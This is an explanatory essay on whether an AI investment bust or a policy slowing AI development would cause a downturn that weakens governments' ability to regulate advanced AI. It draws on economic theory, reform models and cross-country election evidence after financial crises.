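# Would economic downturns weaken governments' ability to govern advanced AI?

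## The question, its terms and who has raised it

AI governance means making and enforcing rules about which AI systems companies may build, what tests they must run first, and who has the power to stop them. Some writers argue that a recession would leave voters angrier and parliaments more divided, and that this would make governments worse at regulating the most advanced AI. Others expect nearly the reverse, because some of the largest reforms on record came just after a crash.

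Either an AI investment bust or a slowdown policy could cause the recession. An AI investment bust is a sharp fall in AI share prices and in spending on data centres and chips, regardless of what happens to AI's abilities. A slowdown policy is a rule or agreement that delays or limits AI development, anything from a short mandatory wait to a full pause. Because a slowdown policy, unlike a bust, is chosen deliberately, its supporters have to weigh any recession it causes, and any political damage from that recession, against its benefits.

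### Three links

The worry is a chain of three claims:

1. An AI investment bust or a slowdown policy causes a downturn, meaning a marked fall in output or growth.
2. The downturn makes politics more divided and more bitter.
3. Governments in divided, bitter countries regulate AI less well.

Any one of these can be false while the other two are true. AI spending could collapse without causing a wider economic downturn if investors moved their money into other industries and central banks cut interest rates in time. A slowdown policy might do even less damage, since a rule against training larger models would still let companies sell the ones they already have.

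A downturn could also leave politics no more divided than before. Voters who blame the party in office sometimes vote it out and give its rival a large majority, which makes legislating easier.

The step people most often take for granted is that bitter politics leads to bad AI rules. Parties that hate each other can still share an enemy, and AI companies are a likely one. In *Bubble Politics*, an essay on what a market fall would do to AI policy, Leicht sees sympathy for a crackdown on technology firms on both the Trump-supporting right and the populist left. So an embittered electorate might produce more AI regulation, though possibly cruder. Whether that would be worse governance depends on whether one fears too little regulation or the wrong regulation.

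If each of three uncertain steps had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all three would hold about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The 70% is made up, and this method can mislead. In a comment under his own post, *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that almost anything looks improbable when someone lists the necessary steps of one path to it and leaves out the other paths. There are other paths here, including several that don't involve a recession.

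### Where the argument comes from

Before the AI boom, Yudkowsky asked in a post on the forum LessWrong whether slow economic growth might be good for "FAI", or friendly AI, meaning AI that reliably keeps to goals that are good for people. His reasons concerned research rather than politics. He thought that safety research depends on insights that have to come one after another, while many teams can share the work of building unsafe AI, so faster growth would speed up unsafe AI more than safety research.

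The commenters raised the political effects. Paul Christiano, later a prominent researcher on AI alignment, expected war and other outside pressures to make things worse, and thought policy-makers would be less likely to handle AI competently when they had other pressing problems. Another commenter expected a slowdown to make people in democracies more willing to gamble on technology to restore growth, and less willing to listen to cautious dissenters. Yudkowsky replied that one could just as easily argue the opposite, since people in a stagnant economy might take warnings about technology seriously and people in a boom might rush ahead. Years later, Eli Tyre added the worry that with slow enough growth society becomes "a lot more bitter and cutthroat". These arguments are all plausible, but nobody offered data to support them.

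The best-known recent version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the debate about AI risk. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when it would be best to launch AI far more capable than humans, judging only by the interests of people already alive. Delay has a downside because those people are dying of disease and old age in the meantime. In most of his models the best delay is short or zero, though it runs to decades or longer where the initial danger is very high and safety research moves slowly. He sums up his position as moving quickly towards the capability and then, if necessary, pausing briefly before full deployment.

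Near the end, Bostrom turns from ideal timing to what might happen in practice, and lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire. The eighth is that a pause leads to recession and general pessimism. People then come to see the world as "a zero-sum battle for a limited set of resources", and conflict and tribalism grow. Bostrom gives this argument two sentences, with no citation, estimate of the recession's size or historical case.

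Bostrom also doesn't say in this item that the conflict and tribalism he mentions would lead governments to regulate AI badly. He makes that connection in a separate item, the twelfth, where the cause is agitation for a pause rather than a recession. The agitation radicalises some people and polarises attitudes to AI until institutions can no longer pass careful safety policy. The three-link chain combines the economic part of one item with the political part of the other.

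He also does not treat the list as a case against all pauses. He calls the ways of backfiring "many and quite plausible", but he mentions possible benefits too, such as more money for safety research as a milder alternative. He writes that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He thinks the side effects depend heavily on the kind of pause. A leading company that uses its head start to take extra precautions runs relatively little risk of them, partly because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium carries more risk, and an international ban has many of the same problems and could also become permanent. He does not say which of these would cause a recession. A few months' delay at one company surely would not, but a worldwide halt to new frontier systems might.

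One commenter in the LessWrong thread on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected curtly to the recession item. The commenter said the conclusion did not follow, because the world economy is nowhere near dependent on artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can) or its forerunners, and asked how the world had ever prospered without AI.

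This is right about living standards, since rich countries were rich before the AI boom and could stay rich without AGI. But a recession doesn't require a permanent loss of prosperity. It happens when spending falls faster than the workers and money it supported can find other uses, and companies are now spending enormous sums in the expectation of AI that does not exist yet. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, cites a figure of over 90% for AI-related investment's share of US growth in the first half of 2025. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a LessWrong post that favors slowing down, puts the share for the whole year at 20% to 40%.

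Those figures are far apart, but even the lower one is enough to show that a pause could affect the economy, though not that it would cause a recession. West (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee that AI spending (over $130 billion in one quarter at four companies) is pulling capital away from other industries. If so, some of that capital would return to them when the AI spending stopped.

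### What it takes to govern AI

Governing capacity is a government's ability to regulate AI, and it has three parts.

Governing AI first requires agreement, because lawmakers have to vote for rules. Ramzanali proposes a new US agency to regulate AI and digital markets, which Congress would have to pass a bill to create. Between states, agreement means a treaty or a looser arrangement. Bostrom imagines the United States and China both suspending large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

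Governing AI also requires the public to tolerate the rules. Suppose a government caps the size of new AI systems, and the cap eliminates construction jobs and delays products that people want. Voters notice those losses immediately, but they can't see a disaster that the cap prevents. A rival party can promise at the next election to lift the cap.

Enforcing AI law takes money and staff. A public testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute has to hire people whom AI companies would pay far more, and it needs computing power to run its tests. A finance ministry can badly weaken an AI law by cutting the budget for enforcing it, without anyone voting to change the law.

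A downturn could strengthen some of these while weakening others. Tax revenue falls in a recession, which hurts enforcement, but an AI investment bust would put engineers out of work and make them easier for a government to hire. Ramzanali suggests that the state could take over data centres left stranded by the bust and run them as a public cloud. A government might come out of a bust with better-equipped regulators but without a majority for passing rules for them to enforce.

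A bust could also damage each part without any recession. Leicht argues that it could damage agreement. Experts on frontier AI won politicians' attention by being right that AI would advance faster than most people expected. A market crash would look like proof that they were wrong, even if the technology kept improving. Leicht expects it would keep improving, since companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. The crash would still give politicians an excuse to ignore warnings about catastrophic risks, and give populists an opening. Leicht allows that a small bust might eventually help, by separating the debate about frontier AI from the commercial success of AI products.

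Bailing out AI companies could weaken public acceptance. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* says that the bailouts after the last financial crisis were unpopular across the political spectrum, and predicts that any bailout of AI firms would be too. A bust could also make agreement between states harder. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) suggests that the United States might respond with new export controls on advanced chips to hold back its rivals, and that countries' approaches to governing AI would diverge. These are forecasts by people who follow policy closely, but there has not yet been an AI bust of this size to test them against.

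### Four events that people call a downturn

Writers on this subject often say "recession" or "crash" for events that have little in common.

| Event | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower growth | Output keeps rising, but less quickly | At 1% a year an economy takes about 70 years to double; at 4%, about 18 |
| Normal recession | Output falls, but banks and lending hold up | The US recession that began in March 2001 |
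| Financial crisis | Banking or credit collapses or nearly does, and a deep recession usually follows | The crisis of 2008 |
| Asset-price fall | Shares or other assets lose much of their value; output may or may not follow | The stock market crash of October 1987, after which US output kept growing |

The 2013 discussion was about slower growth. Bostrom writes of recession without saying what kind. A fall in asset prices, or an AI investment bust that might begin with one, is strictly a downturn only if output or growth also falls.

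One kind of downturn can turn into another. The dot-com crash began as an asset-price fall in March 2000. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost 80% of its value by October 2002, and a normal recession had begun in the meantime. Ramzanali thinks an AI bust could do most of its harm inside the technology industry, or could spread through the whole economy as in 2008, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs. Much depends on who lent the money. AI companies have paid for their data centres partly by borrowing, including from private lending funds that invest the savings of pension and insurance customers. They also own stakes in one another, so losses at one firm could quickly become losses at many. If they had used only their profits, a bust would fall mainly on their shareholders.

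This limits how far past research applies. Studies of elections after bank collapses apply to the politics of an AI bust only if the bust causes lenders to fail. They apply less well to a slowdown policy, because a government could announce it in advance and phase it in, and it might only slightly reduce growth.

### The rival claim, and what evidence can test

According to the crisis-reform hypothesis, economic crises make major policy reform more likely. A crash discredits existing policies and weakens the companies that defended them, so a legislature may quickly pass reforms it had refused for years.

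Ramzanali applies the idea to AI, but argues that Congress will rush to act after a crash and shelve broad reforms unless someone has worked them out beforehand. The paper therefore lists such reforms in advance, including the new regulator and a forced separation of AI developers from data-centre owners, modelled on the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split commercial from investment banking in the United States. By Leicht's argument, a bust that persuaded politicians that AI had been oversold might help rules about debt, jobs or surveillance, but hurt rules about catastrophic risks from AI that they no longer expected.

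The crisis-reform hypothesis and the three-link argument can both be partly true. A crisis might divide voters and still push legislators to pass a law, or it might help one country's regulators while causing an international agreement to collapse.

Economic models and the history of earlier investment booms can help estimate whether a bust or a slowdown policy would cause a downturn, and how deep it would be, but not how voters would react. Election results from many countries can show whether extreme parties gain and parliaments split into smaller groups after a recession or a financial crisis, though countries in crisis usually have other troubles as well. Research within a single country gets closer to cause and effect by comparing towns that lost many jobs, or much public spending, with similar towns that lost little, but it can miss anything that changes the whole country at once. Surveys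 are the most direct evidence on public acceptance, since they can track trust in government and concern about distant risks as the economy worsens, but people's answers may not reliably predict which sacrifices they will accept.

Statistical tests of reform leave voters out and compare how much governments change their policies in a crisis with how much other governments do. This is the most direct test of the crisis-reform hypothesis, but it mostly covers policies such as trade and taxation, where reform is often meant to fix the crisis itself, whereas an AI safety law would not end a recession. Theory can help predict when that difference should matter. Case histories can show the order of events, provided one also looks for crises after which nothing changed. Evidence from AI policy itself doesn't require generalizing from other fields, but the record is short, and nearly all of it comes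 from years when investment was booming.

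## Theories of why hard times block reform or bring it about

The economist Benjamin Friedman developed an older and much fuller version of Bostrom's worry that a recession makes people see the world as a zero-sum battle. In *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Friedman (2006) argues that societies tend to become more tolerant, more generous to the poor and more democratic while most people's living standards are rising, and that this progress stops and often reverses when living standards stall.

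### When people stop getting ahead

Friedman argues that people judge how well they are doing by comparing their lives with what they or their families had before, and with the lives of people nearby. Economists have plenty of evidence that people make both comparisons. Friedman then supposes that the two are substitutes, so that someone who is clearly doing better than before cares less about doing better than the neighbours. If so, growth makes people worry less about rank, because it can make everyone better off than they were. They then put up less resistance when immigrants or poorer groups move up. When growth stops, people can generally feel they are doing well only by doing better than others, so rank matters more to them.

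The argument depends on the two comparisons being substitutes, and Friedman calls this "simply an assumption". But a family with a rising income might start to care more about rank, for instance because it can now compete for a house near the best school.

Friedman cares about the living standards of the majority, not total output. In the five years to 2004, US output grew by 2.6% a year but the median income failed to keep up with inflation, which he thought was a serious warning sign. By the same reasoning, an AI investment bust that mostly hurt shareholders might do little political damage, while an AI boom that enriched only a few people might do a lot.

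The other is time. Friedman pictures people asking how their careers compare with their parents', or what their children can expect, and those judgements change slowly. He says five years is neither long nor trivial for his purposes, whereas the US recession of 2001 lasted eight months.

Friedman's main example is American attitudes to immigrants. He lists the anti-immigrant violence of the 1850s, the agitation of the 1880s and 1890s, the restrictive laws of the 1920s and the backlash of the 1980s and early 1990s, with more welcoming periods in between. He grants that the economy did not drive every change, and his thesis fits the record only loosely. Congress passed the harshest of the 1920s laws in 1924, during a boom (though one that left out many farmers), and it created Social Security in 1935, during the Depression. A review of his book in The American Prospect credits him with reporting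 evidence even where it weakens his case. The thesis is plausible as a tendency over decades, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens in the two years after a crash.

In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the attitude Friedman describes, the belief that one group's gains come at the expense of others. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents online between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that when one ethnic group gets richer, other groups lose, and rated similar statements about non-citizens and citizens, countries that trade with each other, and income classes. People who agreed with one of the four statements tended to agree with the rest, so the researchers combined the answers into an index of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1. They also asked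 how well off each person's household was compared with others, now and in childhood, and how well off their parents' and grandparents' households had been.

People whose families had moved up thought in less zero-sum terms. Each step a respondent had risen above their parents on a five-step income scale was associated with a zero-sum index about 0.02 lower, and steps in earlier generations had a similar association. But the researchers add in a footnote that the pattern came mainly from differences in upward mobility, and that they found less evidence that the amount of downward mobility mattered. This makes the result harder to apply to recessions, which push people down the scale.

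The researchers tested the link with growth directly, using answers from people in 72 countries to one World Values Survey question about zero-sum thinking. People who grew up in times of faster growth gave less zero-sum answers, even after the researchers allowed for age, birth year and country. But the effect is small. One extra percentage point of growth a year over a person's first 20 years was associated with a score about 0.004 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A single year with growth 5 points below trend lowers the 20-year average by only a quarter of a point, which would raise a child's later score by about 0.001. Even growth 3 points lower every year throughout childhood would raise it by only about 0.011.

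These figures concern childhood, so they can't rule out a stronger reaction among adults who lose their jobs. Still, the results did not differ significantly between survey waves, which Chinoy and colleagues take as a sign that short-term changes in people's circumstances were not causing them.

Zero-sum thinking also wouldn't necessarily hurt AI regulation. In the US survey, more zero-sum people wanted more redistribution, more affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. This splits both parties internally, because the most zero-sum Republicans are friendlier to redistribution than other Republicans, and the most zero-sum Democrats are warier of immigration than other Democrats. Someone who believes that AI companies get rich at everyone else's expense would presumably want to regulate them. But a voter who thinks that one country's gain from trade is the other's loss will probably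 see an AI treaty between the United States and China the same way.

### What a poorer society will pay for safety

Hard times could weaken AI safety even if nobody became less tolerant, because poorer people buy less safety. Economists call this an income effect. As people get richer, an extra dollar of spending adds less to their lives and they have a better life to lose, so they will pay more to lower their risk of death.

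Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses a standard formula for it. The value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, u(c) is the wellbeing it brings (with death set at zero), and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) gives the value of a year of life in dollars, and dividing that by c gives v. In the United States, a typical value for a year of life is about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 a person, so v is about 6.

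How fast this value rises with income depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much people consume. Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. If γ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 at a one-in-three risk of extinction, but if γ is 2, it is to stop after four and a half years, at a risk of 4%.

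The same formula can estimate the effect of a downturn. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policy-makers value a life, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person. If c is consumption relative to today's level and v is 6, the dollar value of life is proportional to c × (6 + ln c) when γ is 1, and to 7c² − c when γ is 2. A 3% fall in income lowers c from 1 to 0.97, which reduces the expression from 6 to 5.79 when γ is 1 and from 6 to 5.62 when γ is 2.

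| What happens to income | Worth of avoiding a 1% risk, γ = 1 | Worth of avoiding a 1% risk, γ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| It falls by 3% for good | $96,500 | $93,600 |
| It grows by 2% a year for 30 years | $199,000 | $353,000 |

So a permanent 3% loss of income lowers willingness to pay for safety by about 3.5% to 6.4%. A short recession lowers it less. Someone with 40 years left to live who loses 3% of income for two of them loses 0.15% of lifetime income, and should cut spending on safety by at most about a third of a percent. Thirty years without growth would have a much larger effect, leaving a society willing to pay only half as much for safety as one that grew by 2% a year if γ is 1, and little more than a quarter as much if γ is 2.

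Even the few percent may not matter. Jones finds that in most of his scenarios it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even without counting future generations. Governments spend far less. If they already spend only a small fraction of what the public's own interests would justify, something other than income is causing the shortfall, and a slightly lower ideal amount won't change what they do.

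Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the income effect to the long run. In their model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up to limit the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. They write that "safety is a luxury": the planner adopts dangerous technologies to raise consumption while society is poor, then gives up consumption to make them safe once it is rich. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the yearly risk first rises and then falls, as pollution does in some accounts of economic development. There is a little evidence that real societies behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites earlier work by Jones showing that health has taken a growing share of research spending.

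In this model, permanently halting technology at a level that still carries risk makes catastrophe almost certain in the long run. If the yearly risk stays at 0.1%, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. But a recession only delays technology. At the same yearly risk, a two-year delay would add about 0.2 percentage points to the total risk.

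Using this result to argue against a slowdown policy requires some care, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive it for technology as a whole. They say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce risk more than speeding or slowing everything. A slowdown policy is selective in the same way. They also consider the possibility that the danger comes from each new experiment, regardless of how long society then lives with the outcome. In that case, stopping before the most advanced experiments can lower risk.

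Another problem with assuming that rich societies choose safety is that fear of falling behind or being conquered can make countries pay for dangerous technology no matter how much they consume, as a commenter pointed out in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model leaves out this fear because its planner faces no rival countries. The United States and China are both far richer than they were 30 years ago, and neither wants to be second in AI.

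### Why a crisis might break a deadlock

The theory behind the crisis-reform hypothesis starts with the puzzle of why governments often put off reforms that everyone agrees they will have to make. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, studied this in countries with budget deficits that plainly couldn't last. The political groups agreed that somebody had to pay higher taxes or accept spending cuts, but each wanted it to be somebody else, so each waited for the others to give in. Biologists call this kind of contest a war of attrition, in which two animals fight over a prize, fighting hurts both, and the one that leaves first loses.

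The model works like this:

1. Two groups face a bill. The group that gives in pays more than half of it.
2. Until one gives in, both suffer, for example from inflation. Each knows how much it is suffering but not how much the other is.
3. Very desperate groups give in early. As the months pass without a surrender, each side learns that its opponent is not one of those, and the chance that the opponent will yield in the next month goes down.
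4. A group gives in when waiting is no longer worth it, which happens when

cost of waiting one more period = chance that the other side yields in that period × gain if it does

The groups hold out only because they don't know which of them is suffering more. If they knew, the group suffering more would expect to lose and would give in at once.

Suppose the bill is $100 billion, of which the loser pays 70% and the winner 30%, so winning is worth $40 billion. Waiting costs each side $1 billion a month, after allowing for the payments it puts off. Waiting then makes sense while the chance that the other side yields this month is above 1/40, or 2.5%. If that chance starts at 10% and falls by half a percentage point a month, a group will hold out for 15 months. If a downturn doubles the cost of waiting to $2 billion a month, the group will give in when the chance reaches 5%, after 10 months,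 so reform comes five months sooner.

But suppose the downturn also makes politics more bitter, and the winner now makes the loser pay 90% of the bill. Winning is then worth $80 billion, the threshold returns to 2.5%, and the group again holds out for 15 months. Alesina and Drazen treat an unequal split of the bill as a rough measure of polarisation, and they prove that the more unequal the split, the longer the expected delay. If the split is equal, neither side gains by holding out, so reform comes immediately. A downturn therefore speeds up reform only if it raises the cost of waiting proportionally more than the prize for winning. This is probably the most useful idea in the theoretical literature for the question about AI, because it shows how bitterness could cancel the benefit of a crisis.

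In *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms* (1990), Drazen and Grilli went further and argued that a crisis can leave people better off overall. The crisis they consider is very high inflation, caused by the government printing money while groups argue over taxes. The earlier example, with winning again worth $40 billion, shows how people can end up better off.

| Cost of waiting, per month | Group yields when the monthly chance falls to | Months of delay | Total cost of waiting |
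| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 2.5% | 15 | $15 billion |
| $2 billion | 5% | 10 | $20 billion |
| $3 billion | 7.5% | 5 | $15 billion |
| $3.8 billion | 9.5% | 1 | $3.8 billion |

The moderate crisis in the second row is the worst case, because it hurts more each month but doesn't end the quarrel soon enough to make up for it. In the last row, the pain is so great that the group gives in before much of it has built up. The numbers are invented, and they leave out that a crisis which hurts both sides also makes the opponent more likely to yield. But they fit Alesina and Drazen's remark that hyperinflation is easier to stop than inflation that is merely high.

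Drazen and Grilli add that policies that soften a crisis can delay reform. If wages rise automatically with prices, people can live with inflation for longer, and the quarrel goes on. In their model this leaves expected welfare unchanged, since people suffer less but wait longer. In an AI investment bust, a government bailout might similarly delay new rules by giving companies the money to keep resisting them.

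### Policy windows

The groups in a war of attrition all know roughly what the reform will be, but in AI policy people disagree about what the problem is, let alone who should pay to fix it. The political scientist John Kingdon's theory allows for such disagreement. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy in the late 1970s and published his account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984).

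Kingdon found that problems, proposals and political will develop more or less separately. A disaster or a bad statistic draws officials' attention to a problem. Specialists often work on proposals for years before anyone in power is interested. Political will changes with elections and the national mood. A big change becomes possible when all three are present at once, which Kingdon called a policy window. The window usually closes soon, so it benefits people who already have a proposal, and they may attach it to whatever problem is in the news.

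An economic crash gives politicians a problem to solve and sometimes the will to act, but it doesn't give them a proposal, which is why Ramzanali wants reformers to draft theirs before an AI bust. A crash may also do little to put AI's dangers on the agenda, since an AI investment bust would draw politicians' attention to debt rather than to dangerous AI.

Credit Writedowns' *Do economic crises lead to policy reform?* (2011) argues that political crises bring about more reform than economic ones do. In Kingdon's terms, the fall of a government changes political will directly, whereas a recession changes it only if voters or politicians respond in the right way.

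Kingdon's theory is less precise than the war-of-attrition model. It has no formula, and one can find a problem, a proposal and some political will behind any major law, so it's hard to say what evidence would count against it. It is more useful as a checklist for planning a reform than as a way to predict whether the reform will happen.

### When each theory should hold

These theories conflict less than they seem to, because they describe effects on different timescales. Friedman's comparisons, childhood experience of growth and the income effect all take decades to add up, while a war of attrition can end in months and a policy window can open in a day. Together, the theories imply that a normal recession has some chance of breaking a deadlock but little lasting effect on tolerance or willingness to pay for safety. Decades of stagnation would probably reduce both much more. This could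 be wrong if voters turn against mainstream parties faster than these theories predict, which only election results can show.

The number of parties also matters. If one group can end a deadlock by agreeing to pay, an extra group adds someone who might be desperate enough to do so, but also gives every other group one more opponent to wait for. If every party has a veto, each extra party makes failure more likely. Alesina and Drazen expect reform to come sooner where opponents find it harder to block, and they cite research linking large, short-lived coalitions with bigger deficits. Later statistical work is divided on whether crises bring reform. *Who Adjusts and When?* (Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi, 2006) found that governments are more likely to bring deficits and inflation under control in a crisis, and also when they have large majorities. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and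 colleagues, 2021) found that financial crises go with slower structural reform. If a downturn splits parliament into smaller parties, it removes one of the conditions that help a government act. An international AI agreement is harder still, since every state whose participation is essential has a veto.

Groups that block a plan to close a deficit suffer from the delay, because the deficit causes inflation that hurts them too. A recession is not caused by failing to pass an AI safety law, so it gives the law's opponents no new reason to give in. It may give them a reason to hold out, because companies short of cash will fight harder to avoid the cost of complying. In the example, if the cost of waiting stays at $1 billion a month while the prize for winning rises from $40 billion to $50 billion, the group holds out for 16 months instead of 15. A law against the kind of borrowing that caused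 an AI bust is closer to the deficit case, at least if lenders refuse to come back until it passes.

Who or what voters blame for a downturn may matter most. If they blame AI companies, the companies lose political allies and policymakers listen more to their critics. But if a government limits the training of new AI systems and a recession follows, the opposition will blame the limit, whether or not it was the main cause. The safety rule is then the problem getting public attention, repeal is the proposal that's ready, and the political will comes from people who have lost their jobs. The recession would lead to reform, as the crisis-reform hypothesis predicts, but in the form of deregulation.

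## Elections after recessions and financial crises across countries

Friedman's theory implies that hard times change people's politics only over decades. If so, elections a few years after a recession should look much like the ones before it. Economists have checked this against more than a century of election results and found it roughly true after normal recessions since the Second World War, but not after banking collapses.

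Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) assembled the largest body of evidence in *Going to Extremes*, covering 827 national elections in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014 and the dates of 103 financial crises. They count only crises that affect a country's whole banking system. They call a recession financial if such a crisis broke out within a two-year window around the peak in output, and normal otherwise.

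Their far-right category includes fascist and other anti-democratic parties, as well as the milder nationalist and anti-immigrant parties that have emerged since the Second World War, such as the UK Independence Party and the Dutch Party for Freedom. Their record of far-right votes starts in 1919 because the sources on earlier parties are too poor.

### After a banking collapse

Funke and colleagues use a method called local projections. For every country and year, they work out how much the far-right vote changed over the next year, the next two years and so on up to five. For each of these periods they then estimate

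change in far-right vote = country's usual change + extra change if a recession began + effects of growth and inflation

with one extra change for financial recessions and another for normal ones. The five estimates in a row trace how the vote typically moves after each kind of recession. Comparing the two kinds is a tougher test than comparing crises with good years, because it takes out whatever all recessions do.

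Five years after a financial recession begins, the far-right vote is typically about 30% higher than at the start. At that rate, a party with 6% of the vote would rise to 7.8%, and one with 25% would rise to 32.5%. A gain of 1.8 points rarely changes who governs, but a gain of 7.5 points can make a party the largest in parliament. Several far-right parties in Europe are now nearer to 25% than to 6%. However, the far-right vote averaged about 6% before the crises in the data, and nobody knows whether a party that already has more than a quarter of the vote would grow in the same proportion.

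Simple averages show a bigger increase in the far-right vote, from about 6% in the five years before a crisis to about 10% in the five years after. Some countries had larger increases. Norway's Progress Party went from 3.7% in 1985 to 13% in 1989, after a banking crisis, and right-wing parties in Sweden went from under 1% in 1988 to 6.8% in 1991. But in Ireland, which had one of the worst banking collapses of 2008, Funke and colleagues could not find any far-right party with electoral success.

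The far left did not make matching gains. Its vote after crises was not reliably different from its vote in other years, even with Italy's Five Star Movement, which won a quarter of the vote in 2013, counted as far left.

For AI regulation, the effect of crises on governments may matter more than their effect on the far right. Since 1950, governing parties have won 4.4 percentage points less of the vote in the five years after a crisis than in other years, and their average share was about 50%. Parliaments gained roughly one party, and the chance that two randomly chosen members belonged to different parties rose by about 6 percentage points. Funke and colleagues found none of this fragmentation before the Second World War. Their results for the years after 1980 confirm an earlier finding by Mian, Sufi and Trebbi.

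In the years after these crises, each point of vote share that governing parties lost was associated with about 0.022 more major government crises a year, meaning events that threatened to bring the government down. The typical loss of 4.4 points would therefore mean roughly one extra government crisis every ten years, which is a real loss of stability but far from a breakdown of government.

The average number of general strikes, riots and anti-government demonstrations also rose, from about 1.2 a year before a crisis to just under 3 a year after it. Since 1950, the increase has come from strikes and demonstrations rather than riots.

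Most of these effects fade within ten years. The rise in the far-right vote is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero after the eighth year, though the central estimate is still as high as 20% in the tenth. *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015), a summary for general readers, calls this comforting. It is less comforting if advanced AI needs rules soon, because support for governments is weakest two or three years after the recession starts, and the far-right vote keeps rising until about the fifth year.

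### Recessions without a banking collapse

Financial recessions tend to be deep, so the political damage might come from the depth of the recession rather than the financial crisis. To check, Funke and colleagues identified severe normal recessions, in which output per head fell faster than in the average financial recession. Since 1950, that means a fall of more than 2.55% a year.

The table gives the change in the logarithm of the far-right vote after five years, multiplied by 100. Small figures are close to percentage changes, but a figure of 33 means a rise of about 39%. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to rule out no change.

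| Period | Financial recession | Normal recession | Severe slump without a financial crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1919–2014 | 33 | 8 | 12* |
| 1919–1938 | 38 | 22 | 26 |
| 1950–2014 | 36 | 9* | 29* |

Since 1950, the far right has gained little from normal recessions, and government vote shares, the number of parties and street protest have stayed roughly unchanged. This result matters most for an AI investment bust because the study classes the US recession after the dot-com crash as normal. If an AI bust went the same way, a far-right party with 25% of the vote would typically gain about 2 points. These results would not apply to a bust that brought down banks. The study doesn't show which pattern would follow a bust that ruined private lending funds but left the banks standing, because its definition of a crisis covers only banks.

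The evidence that severe non-financial slumps differ politically from financial crises is weaker than Funke and colleagues suggest. They write that they do not observe similar political dynamics after severe shocks that were not financial. That holds for the first two years, when the far-right vote did not rise. By the fifth year, however, the postwar estimate of the rise is 29, not far below the figure for financial recessions, with a margin of error from about −12 to 70. Funke and colleagues list fewer than 20 such slumps since 1950, including Finland's after 2008. The True Finns party won 4.1% of the Finnish vote in 2007 and 19.1% in 2011. Funke and colleagues present this as an example of what followed the global financial crisis, but they list no Finnish banking crisis in 2008, so they count the slump as non-financial in their statistics.

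Voters treat governments differently after severe slumps than after financial crises. Three years after the downturn began, governing parties' share of the vote was up by about 9% in severe slumps and down by about 7% in financial recessions. People seem to rally behind a government that is coping with a disaster, as long as they don't hold it responsible.

Funke and colleagues offer three explanations for why banking crises are worse than other recessions, but do not test them. Voters may treat an oil shock or a war as bad luck, but blame a banking crisis on policy failures and favouritism. Governments usually bail out the banks, which is very unpopular. Banking crises may also cause more bitter disputes between creditors and debtors, or widen inequality more than other recessions do.

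An AI investment bust could bring both bailouts and bad debts. If a policy to slow AI caused a recession, blame would matter more, and voters might be angrier than the recession's size would suggest. The nearest precedent may be the US recession of 1981–82, which the Federal Reserve largely caused by raising interest rates to stop inflation. That recession offers no evidence about the far-right vote, however, because Funke and colleagues found no electorally successful far-right party in the United States.

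This is a serious gap, since most of the leading AI companies are American. American voters who move towards nationalism mostly do so within the Republican Party, and a study that counts votes for separate far-right parties misses this shift. China, the other leading AI power, has no competitive national elections to study.

### Whether slow growth is enough

*Growth and Extremism* (Brueckner and Gruener, 2016) found that slower growth helps the far right even without a financial crisis. It used Eurobarometer surveys from 16 European countries between 1970 and 2002, in which about 1,100 people per country said twice a year how they would vote if a general election were held the next day. On average, 1.6% chose a far-right party. When growth over the previous half-year was one percentage point lower, far-right support was about 0.14 percentage points higher, after controlling for lasting differences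 between countries and for events that affected all of them at once. Support for the far left did not respond to growth.

Some summaries give a much larger figure. *The predictability of political extremism*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reports that when growth is one percentage point lower, the far-right vote share rises by one percentage point. In the 2016 paper, an effect of nearly that size appears only in the eight countries with more equal incomes. In the other eight, most of the estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

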